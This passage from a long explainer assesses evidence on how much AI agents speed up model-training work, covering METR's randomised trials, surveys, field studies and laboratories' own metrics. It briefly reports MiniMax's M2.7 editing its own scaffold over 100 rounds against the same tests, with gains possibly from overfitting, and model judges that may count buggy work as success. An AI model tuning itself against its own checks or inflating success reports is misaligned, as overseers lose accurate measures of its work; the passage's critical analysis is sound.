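| 6 | The training code does what it should | Printed examples with the counted tokens marked, a token-by-token template comparison, the one-batch results, and losses from one GPU and several |
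| 7 | The scoring works | Results for known right and wrong answers in several formats, and a sample of rejected answers that a person has read |
| 8 | Someone other than the author has reviewed the code | Comments from a different model family, its success rate on planted bugs, and a person's approval of the data and scoring code |
| 9 | The result is repeatable | A rerun from a clean copy with a new random seed, with a score within the normal variation between runs |
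| 10 | The gain holds on new questions | Scores on a hidden test or an edited version of the benchmark, with the margin of error and the scores of the previous model |
| 11 | The model has not lost other skills | Scores before and after training on tests that the agent was not trying to improve |
| 12 | A named person accepts the remaining risks | A signed decision that lists every failed or skipped check and the reason for accepting the run anyway |

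## Measuring the time saved on individual tasks

Checking an agent's work takes time, and any estimate of the time the agent saves has to include it. An engineer who could write a training script in ninety minutes loses time if an agent writes it in ten minutes but the engineer then spends two hours checking and repairing it. The estimate should compare the time the whole job takes with AI, from the first prompt to the accepted result, with the time the same job takes without AI. Nobody can measure both fairly with the same engineer, who would already know the answer the second time.

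Ordinary work records aren't a reliable measure of the time AI saves, because engineers choose when to use it. Suppose the tasks a team did with an agent took one hour on average, and the tasks it did without one took three. The agent may have made the work three times as fast, or the engineers may have kept the hard tasks for themselves. If a coin flip decides whether engineers may use AI on each task, the two groups of tasks differ in difficulty only by chance, and with enough tasks those differences mostly cancel out.

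### What to settle before the coin flip

Random assignment works only if the task, the standard for finished work and the way of counting time are all settled beforehand.

An engineer who knows that AI is allowed might expand "fix the data loader" into "rewrite the data loader and add a dashboard". The AI group would then have larger tasks, and AI would look slower than it is. The standard for finishing a task also matters, because writing a script that runs is much less work than writing one that passes its tests and a colleague's review. If an agent works for forty minutes while the engineer answers email, researchers must decide beforehand whether to count those minutes. For training code, they must also decide whether to count the time each test run takes on a GPU.

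The measured time saving also depends on the choice of tasks. In earlier experiments with set exercises, developers took 21% to 56% less time with AI, a speed-up of about 1.3× to 2.3×. The highest figure comes from a test in which developers wrote a very basic web server. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that this task is unlike most software work, and that models' training data probably includes many such servers.

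### METR's trial of early 2025

Becker and colleagues at METR tested how AI affects the time developers take on real work. They recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects, which averaged over a million lines of code, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their own project for five years on average. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long every task would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to allow or forbid AI on each of the 246 tasks.

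When AI was allowed, the developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers submitted each change as a pull request, a proposed set of edits that another developer typically reviews. They reported their working time, including time spent on corrections after the review, and recorded their screens so that METR could check whether they followed the rules.

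The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%.

For a task that takes two hours without AI, the developers estimated that AI cut the time to about 1 hour 36 minutes, but the measured effect would raise it to about 2 hours 23 minutes. They could not have noticed this difference from experience, because they never did the same task both with and without AI.

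Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Many of the causes were specific to the setting, and the paper warns against concluding that AI is useless elsewhere or that later models would do no better. People who have spent five years in a codebase already know where most changes belong, so they plausibly have less to gain from AI than newcomers do. The models tested are also old now. The result is still important because it measures how badly skilled people can misjudge their own time.

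### METR's second trial

METR began a new trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more varied projects. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks.

If AI changes the time a task takes by a fraction c, the speed-up is

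speed-up = 1 / (1 + c)

A change of −18% therefore gives 1/0.82, or about 1.22×. The table shows the converted results of both trials, with 95% intervals for the first trial and the intervals METR published for the second.

| Figure | Change in task time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32× |
| Early 2025, developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 1.25× |
| Early 2025, measured | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84× (0.72× to 0.98×) |
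| Later trial, returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22× (0.92× to 1.61×) |
| Later trial, new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04× (0.92× to 1.18×) |

Both later intervals are consistent with no effect. The estimates suggest that the returning developers went from losing time to saving it, but that group has only ten people.

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably higher than measured, mainly because developers kept some tasks out of the trial (METR, 2026). Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

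Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI cuts three of them to half an hour and makes no difference to the other seven. The ten tasks then take 15.5 hours instead of 20, a speed-up of 1.29×. If the developer withholds the three tasks where AI helps from the trial, the trial will show no speed-up.

Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to decline. Others joined but were less likely to finish a task when AI was forbidden, and one finished none of those tasks. If people mostly abandon the longest tasks, the tasks they do finish make work without AI look faster than it is.

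Running agents in parallel made the recorded hours unreliable. Suppose a developer gives two agents one task each, and each agent runs for an hour but needs 20 minutes of the developer's attention. The developer has worked for 40 minutes. If the time sheet shows an hour for each task, the tasks appear to have taken three times as much of the developer's time as they did.

METR points out that only a minority of tasks were withheld and a minority of developers were missing, which limits the error. It thinks AI probably saved developers more time in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase. The trial can't rule out a 1.5× or 2× speed-up for the people who use agents most, because they stayed away.

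### What people say they save

Surveying people costs much less than running a trial. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The median respondent reported working 3× as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median was between 1.4× and 2×, depending on the wording of the question.

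Looking back, respondents also estimated a 1.3× gain in value for March 2025. METR's first trial, which was running at that time, measured a slowdown. The two studies covered different people, and value isn't the same as time, so the survey could still be right. But METR gives several reasons to doubt that the gains were as large as reported. Its own staff, who know about the first trial, reported lower gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR was able to check public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI.

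Part of the difference between 3× and 2× comes from people changing what they work on. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives an example of an engineer who writes documents and pull requests. A document takes an hour with or without AI. A pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The engineer always spends half of an eight-hour day on each, so AI raises the day's output from 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests to 4 of each. Three calculations give three different speed-ups:

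- The old day's work took 8 hours and would now take 4.8, so the speed-up is 1.67×.
- The new day's work takes 8 hours and would have taken 24 without AI, so the speed-up is 3×.
- If the value of a day is the square root of documents times pull requests, it has risen by a factor of 2.24.

METR shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the gain in value always lies between the other two. The main assumption is that people know where AI helps and divide their time sensibly. The first trial gives some reason to doubt this.

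People get the 3× figure when they ask how long last week's work would have taken them without AI. METR suspects that staff who answer Anthropic's internal surveys think of their gains this way. Epoch AI had language models estimate how long engineers' AI-assisted work would have taken by hand. It treats the resulting saving as an upper bound for the same reason: without AI, the engineers would have built less, or built something else.

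### Why more output is not less time

Field studies follow people in their normal jobs, so they avoid the problem of volunteers who refuse to work without AI. But they usually measure how much people produce rather than how long each task takes.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. The company paid for AI tools without usage limits. From early 2025 to April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose 2.09×, from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

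That increase includes everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they started using the tools, and compared this with the change in their coworkers' output over the same months. Their main estimate is 1.46×. The size of the effect is uncertain because nobody assigned the tools at random. Two stricter methods, which compare each new user only with people who had not yet started, gave averages of about 1.14× and 1.18×, and neither is clearly different from no effect. He and colleagues argue that both methods underestimate a benefit that grows with practice.

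The developers don't seem to have met the target by cheating. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so they had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Even so, 1.46× as many pull requests doesn't mean that each one took 1/1.46 of the time. The new ones were larger, and some may be things nobody would have built before. Some of the work also moved to reviewers, as the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and more of the remaining reviews were approvals without a comment. If an author saves an hour but a reviewer spends an extra half hour, the company saves only half an hour. Skipping the review saves the full hour but adds risk. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is mildly reassuring, but that measure excludes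 faults nobody has noticed.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. For developers who had adopted every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, the gain shrinks at almost every step from written code to finished software:

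| What the study counted | Output with AI, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of edits) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3× |

A gain measured in lines of code would be 13 times as large as one measured in releases. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps had risen in four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

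Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain to steps that still need people, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single step in which code and human effort start out equally important, and human effort stays fixed, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)

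Output rises to 1.24× with 2.8 times as much code, and only to 1.26× with unlimited code. The equal weights are illustrative, but any weights produce a ceiling, as in Amdahl's law.

### How little of this concerns people who train models

The participants in METR's trials maintain open-source software. The company in He and colleagues' study sells a customer support platform. Demirer and colleagues counted public projects and apps. They note that their data leaves out internal company software, which includes most training code. Of the studies above, only METR's survey singled out researchers, and it recorded their opinions.

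These results might not carry over to training work, and it is hard to say whether they would overstate or understate the savings there. A study by He and colleagues found a gain of 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Much training code is new, which suggests larger savings. But training work also involves more waiting for GPUs, and an engineer who checks properly for silent bugs, such as a wrong loss mask, may use up much of the time saved.

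METR's RE-Bench, an early attempt to measure machine-learning work directly, gave human experts and AI agents the same seven research-engineering tasks in 2024. With two hours in total per task, the best agents of the time scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents. Those agents are long out of date, but the result shows why a comparison has to hold either the time or the score constant, since the time allowed determined whether the agents or the experts did better.

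RE-Bench compared agents with people, so it couldn't show how much time a person saves by working with an agent. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a newer pilot that comes closer to measuring this. Every participant had eight hours of active human time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8×.

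This is the most relevant of these results for training work, and it comes from a comparison that assigned the model at random. But it measures Fable 5's speed-up over Opus 4.6, an older model. Fable 5's speed-up over unaided work would also be 1.8× if Opus 4.6 had no effect on this task, but 2.7× if Opus 4.6 already made people 1.5 times as fast. The pilot used a single task, of a kind that suits agents well. It also counted only human working time, so a participant who waited a long time for the agent could still have a large speed-up.

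### A trial that a team could run

Suppose ten engineers on a post-training team want to know how much time an agent saves them on changes to their code. They could proceed as follows:

1. **Draw the tasks from past work.** A colleague who won't take part picks 50 finished changes at random, 25 from before the team used agents and 25 from recent months. For each, the colleague restores the code to its earlier state and removes the solution from the project's history. Random selection stops people from withholding tasks. The two halves also give separate speed-ups for old and new kinds of work, and by METR's reasoning the gain in value probably lies between them.
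2. **Write down what counts as finished.** A data-loading change might have to pass a set of hidden tests, produce the same tokens as the old loader and complete a 100-step training run with a normal loss. A reviewer who doesn't know whether the author used AI then accepts the change or sends it back.
3. **Assign people and tools at random.** Two engineers do each task separately, and a coin flip decides which of them may use the agent. Each engineer does ten tasks, five with AI and five without. Nobody gets a task twice or one they worked on originally, because, as *We need to get serious about uplift studies* stresses, someone who has seen a task before will do much better at it.
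4. **Record human time and elapsed time separately.** Human time includes writing prompts, reading the agent's code, making corrections and reviewing. Elapsed time also includes waiting for agents and GPUs. Engineers work on one task at a time. If they normally run several agents at once, the team should assign whole days instead, with a list of tasks for each day, and divide the day's total hours by the number of accepted tasks.
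5. **Keep every attempt.** An attempt stops after, say, six hours of human time, and an unfinished one counts as six hours in the group to which the coin flip assigned it. If most unfinished attempts are in the group without AI, the measured speed-up is probably too low.
6. **Ask for forecasts and beliefs.** Each engineer estimates the time with and without AI before the coin flip, and the saving afterwards. If they turn out to overestimate it by 30 percentage points, the team knows how far to trust its next survey.

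Fewer people would drop out if the trial were scheduled as a short block of ordinary paid work. For the same reason, METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay.

For each task, the team divides the time without AI by the time with AI, then takes the geometric mean of the 50 ratios. It should also divide the total hours without AI by the total hours with it. The two figures can differ a great deal. If AI cuts a one-hour task to 15 minutes and leaves a nine-hour task unchanged, the geometric mean is 2×, but the total falls only from 10 hours to 9.25, a speed-up of 1.08×. The team should use the second figure to plan its workload.

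Fifty tasks are enough to detect a large effect and not a small one. Two engineers can take very different times over the same task even with the same tools. If the natural logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of 0.8, which is a guess that the team can replace with its own figure after the first few tasks, the 95% interval for n tasks runs from the measured speed-up divided by k to the speed-up multiplied by k, where

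k = e^(1.96 × 0.8 / √n)

With 50 tasks, k is about 1.25. A measured speed-up of 1.5× would have an interval from 1.2× to 1.9×, so the team could be fairly sure of a real saving. A measured speed-up of 1.22×, the figure for METR's returning developers, would have an interval starting just below 1×. With 200 tasks, k falls to about 1.12, but the measurement takes four times as much work.

*We need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates that 50 one-hour tasks with AI would cost roughly $10,000 for each new model, or about $200 an hour. At that rate, if tasks took two hours without AI and 80 minutes with it, the 100 attempts, half of them with AI, would take about 167 hours and cost about $33,000, not including setting up the tasks and reviewing the results. When a new model comes out, the team could save money by comparing it with the previous model, as METR's pilot did. The team would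 need new tasks or new engineers, and it should again assign both models at random rather than reuse last year's times, because those came from engineers with a year less practice with agents.

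## What the laboratories report about their own work

The AI companies have the engineers, tasks and agents to run such a trial on their own training code, but the figures they publish come mostly from activity logs, staff polls and ratings by their own models. Although these figures cover the people who build the leading models, whom outside studies largely miss, nearly all of them could rise even if no one saved any time.

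### Shares of code

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code in May 2026. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because the software that attributes the lines misses some of Claude's, and the lines not credited to Claude include code that other programs generated automatically. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but they also counted scripts and experimental code. Researchers write a lot of such code, so the higher estimate may be more accurate for training work.

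Claude's share of the code can rise even if people write as much as before. Suppose an engineer who writes 100 lines a day now has Claude add 400 lines of tests and logging that nobody would have written otherwise. Claude's share goes from zero to 80%, but the engineer has saved no time.

Anthropic's own numbers don't settle whether its engineers write less code themselves than they did in 2024. If a typical engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, the eightfold rise that the company reports brought the figure to 800 by the second quarter of 2026. If Claude wrote 80% of those, the other 160 are more than the engineer's entire output in 2024, but if it wrote 90%, the remainder is 80. This estimate is rough, because it applies a company-wide share to a typical engineer. Engineers probably do type much less than they did, and one employee quoted by Anthropic had written no code for about five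 months, but that is an anecdote.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. In April 2026 he put the share at 75%, with engineers approving the code. Such percentages are hard to compare between companies because they may include both short completions that an engineer accepts while typing and whole files that an agent wrote. An engineer who accepts a completion saves a few keystrokes but still has to work out what the line should do.

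### Sessions that succeed

Anthropic has a Claude model judge whether sessions in Claude Code clearly succeeded without the user having to correct anything. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

The success rate is more informative than a count of lines, since failed attempts waste time. But it also depends on which tasks staff give Claude and how closely they check the results. Staff will stop asking for things they learn Claude does badly. They will also make fewer corrections if they read the code less carefully, and the judge may then count a session as a success even though the code contains a bug. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can affect the rates in the short term.

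The crash in the training jobs, which Claude traced in two hours, belonged to this hardest group of tasks. If a working day has eight hours, the estimate of two to three days for a person implies a speed-up of 8× to 12×. That is the result for one success that the company selected. An engineer who has to decide whether to give Claude the next crash should also consider the failures. Suppose a person would need 20 hours, Claude takes two, and in the 24% of cases where Claude doesn't succeed the person has to start from scratch. The average time is then

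2 + 0.24 × 20 = 6.8 hours

The speed-up is about 2.9× instead of 10×. This estimate is too low in that many of the unsuccessful sessions probably need only a small correction, but it also leaves out the time people spend finding out that an attempt has failed, which would reduce the speed-up.

This is still one of the better examples. Tens of thousands of jobs were crashing, so finding the cause a day or two earlier plausibly saved calendar time as well as an engineer's hours.

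### Staff estimates, from 4× to 12×

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced around 4× as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without any AI model. The question covered only the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some of the extra work that inflates estimates in other surveys. Respondents still had to compare their output with that of an imaginary colleague without AI.

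Anthropic expects that the true gain was "somewhat lower", partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases. Developers in METR's first trial believed they had a speed-up of 1.25× when the measured figure was 0.84×, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. The same proportional error would reduce 4× to about 2.7×. There is no particular reason to expect the same error from researchers with a much better model, but an error that large is clearly possible.

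METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report, and recommended a bigger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative in its summary of the survey.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported on an investigation with access to the company's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the most capable internal model reported being, on average, around 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

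The 12× comes from informal Slack polls and interviews. It is also an average, whereas the 4× was a median, and a few very high answers can raise an average much more than a median. If eight people report 5× and two report 40×, the average is 12× and the median is 5×. The people who use the newest internal model may also be those with the most to gain from it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR calling the self-reports "challenging to interpret". The self-reports are far above METR's own estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, whatever the cause.

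### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. "Leads" is one level on a six-step scale that Epoch AI developed. The descriptions below follow Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and the example of a slow data loader is invented.

| Level | Division of work | The slow data loader |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | No AI involvement | An engineer finds and fixes the problem alone |
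| AL1 and AL2 | AI gives smaller amounts of help | The engineer asks a chatbot what a function does |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of the task under close human direction | The engineer finds the slow step, and an agent rewrites it as instructed |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of the task from a high-level prompt, and a person supervises | The engineer asks for faster loading and reviews the result |
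| AL5 | AI works without a person | An agent notices the problem, decides to fix it, tests the fix and deploys it |

In August, Claude was at AL4 for 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It was at AL3 or higher for more than 90% of the work, and at AL5 for none. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives a starting figure of 1% in March. If so, nearly all of the rise happened within five months.

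*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how Anthropic made the index. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026. It grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, including 378 at the finest. Claude then researched how people did each kind of task and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels of AI involvement.

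These levels describe who does what, not how long it takes. If an engineer used to give an agent five instructions for a task and now gives it one, the task may move from AL3 to AL4, even if the agent takes longer and the review takes as long as before. The index can also make a change look more sudden than it was, because it reports the share of work above a threshold. If a quarter of the work was just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement in the model would be enough to produce the whole rise.

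Another weakness is that Claude models rated Claude's work from written records. An engineer might write "Claude fixed the loader" on Slack without mentioning the two hours of steering it took. The way people write about agents has probably also changed since February, which could distort the trend in the ratings as well as their level. Anthropic could check the ratings fairly easily by asking the engineers who did a few hundred of the tasks to rate them independently.

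Suppose, however, that the 26% is accurate, that these tasks used to take 26% of people's working time, and that they now take none. By Amdahl's law, the speed-up from these tasks alone would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35×. AL3 work could save more time in total because there is much more of it, but the 26% doesn't measure that.

### OpenAI's agent-workdays

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours of running time, for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 agent-workdays come to 24.8 agent-hours per person per day, and that the total includes agents started by other agents.

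A slower agent would raise this figure, and so would running four agents on the same bug, even if the researcher discards three of the attempts. If waiting counts as running time, one agent that watches a training run for 24 hours adds three agent-workdays, nearly all of the 3.1, although a program with a fixed threshold might have done the same job. OpenAI says that monitoring runs is one of the uses that grew notably this year.

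Running time can be a very misleading measure of how much labour agents provide. The Business Times reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. If they ran around the clock, they would add up to 90,000 eight-hour workdays every day, but Anthropic clearly did not gain the equivalent of 90,000 researchers.

OpenAI also measures agent use in dollars, at the prices outside customers pay. Its median researcher, ranked by agent use, uses more than $600 of model time a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and the people who build infrastructure. If an engineer's time costs $200 an hour, $600 buys three hours of work and $7,000 buys 35. At those prices, the heaviest users' agents would have to replace more than four days of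 human work each day to save as much as they cost. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, and an agent's work may be worth more than the labour it replaces. But spending also rises when an agent repeatedly rereads a large codebase or runs overnight on an approach that doesn't work.

The company also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. It says its available computing power has grown significantly since 2025, which would allow more experiments even if agents saved no time.

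Some of OpenAI's less prominent evidence is more persuasive. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the questions. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for help with failing experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. More agent activity doesn't automatically lower these numbers, and each question an agent answers correctly saves time for both the person asking and the person who would have answered. The declines don't show how much faster the work has become, and some of the agents' answers may be wrong.

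### The "research intern"

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and it says it has met that goal. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

This definition doesn't include a success rate, so it could cover both a system that completes one such task in ten and one that completes nine in ten, though only the second would save much time. It also doesn't specify how much direction the system may need. In the six months before the report, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Agents are likely to need more help with tasks that would take a person several days.

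An intervention could be a five-word reminder or an hour of debugging, so the figure doesn't directly measure lost time. Even a short intervention takes attention, because somebody has to notice that the agent needs help. A researcher can concentrate on other work more easily when an agent runs alone for six hours than when it needs checking every half hour.

OpenAI uses a model-based classifier to decide which tasks succeeded, and leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. Leaving them out could make the reported success rates too high. Suppose that 60 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail, and the other 20 also fail but the classifier can't confirm it. The reported rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%, but the true rate is 60%.

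The same report sorts agents' output by type of work, from deciding what to do, through design and coding, to communicating the findings. The categories come from a taxonomy by Epoch AI, which had suggested using such a taxonomy to classify companies' usage logs and to survey researchers about how much AI helps with each kind of task. At OpenAI, high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the tokens that agents write. OpenAI says that people still make the decisions, but this small fraction doesn't prove it. Planning would be a small share even if agents made every decision, because a decision to try RL next takes a sentence, while the training script takes thousands of tokens.

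### GPT-5.3-Codex and MiniMax M2.7

OpenAI gave a more concrete account in February 2026, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The company described it as its first model that was instrumental in creating itself. The team used early versions to debug the model's own training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. Finding a fault early in a long training run can save days, but OpenAI's account doesn't include a comparison with how long the same work took on the previous model.

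The Chinese company MiniMax said in March 2026 that its model M2.7 could handle 30% to 50% of the workflow of a reinforcement-learning research team, including reading logs, fixing code and launching experiments. If that were a share of people's time, and the model's part needed no human time, the speed-up would be between 1.43× and 2×. If it is a share of the steps, the saving could be much smaller, because agents tend to take over the short, routine steps first.

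MiniMax also had M2.7 improve its own scaffold, the software around the model, without changing the model's parameters. For more than 100 rounds, M2.7 studied its failures, changed the scaffold's code, ran the tests and kept or reverted the change. The company reported a 30% improvement on its internal tests. Because so many rounds of changes were selected on the same tests, part of the gain may be luck or overfitting to those tests, as in the speedrun.

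### What an outside reviewer could see

METR's investigation at Anthropic shows what data a company can use to study how AI affects its own work. According to thezvi, METR's researchers saw internal scores for unreleased models, data on algorithmic efficiency, surveys by team, the company's own speed-up analyses and records of work that agents did alone. They also interviewed about 15 key staff. They were told that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and much less by working fully autonomously.

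The public can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted in a reply that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much", and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

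Companies can understate how fast their research is accelerating as well as exaggerate it. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A company that sells coding agents has a reason to make them look useful, but it also has reasons to play down how fast its research is moving, since rapid acceleration may trigger its own safety commitments and attract regulators.

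| Measure | Value | Date | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code that Anthropic attributes to Claude | over 80% | May 2026 | Whether people write less code than before |
| New code at Google that AI generated | 75% | April 2026 | How much of an engineer's day went into typing |
| Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic | 8× the 2024 level | second quarter of 2026 | Whether the extra code was needed |
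| Success of Claude Code on the most open-ended tasks | 76% | May 2026 | How long the tasks took, or whether users missed bugs |
| One crash in Anthropic's training jobs | 2 hours, against an estimated 2–3 days | reported June 2026 | How often similar attempts fail |
| Median estimate of 130 Anthropic research staff | about 4× output | March 2026 | Measured time with and without AI |
| Average estimate of staff using Anthropic's best internal model | about 12× productivity | reported November 2026 | The typical user's gain |
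| Anthropic's R&D work that Claude "leads" | 26% | August 2026 | Time saved, or an independent rating |
| Agents' running time at OpenAI | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | mid-August 2026 | Useful work done in that time |
| Daily agent use of the median OpenAI researcher | over $600 | mid-August 2026 | The value of the results |
| Successful 4–8 hour tasks at OpenAI that needed human help | over half | six months before September 2026 | How long the help took |
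| Research workflow that MiniMax M2.7 can handle | 30–50% | March 2026 | The share of people's time this represents |

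## Whether faster tasks make models arrive sooner

A company could report all of these figures accurately and still take as long as before to finish its next model. In the 100-day project used earlier to explain Amdahl's law, coding takes 30 days. The other 70 might consist of 40 days of waiting for training runs, 20 of review and decisions, and 10 of evaluation.

| Change | Coding | Waiting for runs | Review and decisions | Evaluation | Total | Speed-up |
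|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 100 days | 1× |
| Coding 5× faster | 6 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 76 days | 1.32× |
| Coding 5× faster, review grows by half | 6 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 86 days | 1.16× |
| Instant coding | 0 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 70 days | 1.43× |
| Coding 5× faster, experiments four at a time | 6 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 61 days | 1.64× |

Faster coding saves 24 days, but the project loses ten of them again if the extra code makes review grow by half.

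Review can delay a change by more than the hours people spend reviewing it. If reviewers can check eight changes a day and engineers with agents submit ten, the backlog grows by two a day. After 30 working days it reaches 60 changes, and a new change waits seven and a half days for review, even though it took less time to write than before.

### Shorter waits

The waiting time, which is fixed in Amdahl's formula, changes in the last row of the table. Suppose the 40 days consist of a 20-day main run and 20 one-day experiments, which the team used to run one after another because it couldn't prepare them any faster. If agents let the team prepare four at a time, the experiments take five days. The total GPU-hours stay the same, but the team needs four times as many GPUs during those five days. This doesn't work if each experiment depends on the result of the previous one.

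Smaller experiments also give results sooner. Training a model a quarter of the size on the same data takes roughly a quarter of the time, but the result may not hold for the full-size model.

The formula can also overstate the saving, because it holds only if the stages happen one after another. If engineers were already writing the evaluation code during the main run, writing it faster doesn't make the model ready any sooner.

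Large companies use most of their research computing for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If agents prepare five times as many experiments and the GPUs are already busy, most of the new experiments have to wait. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, but a company can start more agents much faster than it can install more GPUs.

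### Whether labour can replace compute

How much does extra labour help if the supply of GPUs stays the same? Economists often combine two inputs, here labour L and experimental compute E, in a formula such as

research output = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ sets how well one input can replace the other. It is easier to interpret as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which Demirer and colleagues estimated at 0.25 for AI's output and human effort in software projects. If L and E both start at 1 and only labour grows, research output rises as follows:

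| σ | 10× the labour | 100× the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (every experiment needs fixed amounts of both) | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 1 (output is the square root of L × E) | 3.2× | 10× | none |
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | none |

People who expect a high σ can point out that extra labour gets more out of the same GPUs. Agents can speed up the training code, stop failing runs early and think longer about which experiment to run. The argument for a low σ is that many ideas can be shown to work only in a large run, however much thought goes into them beforehand.

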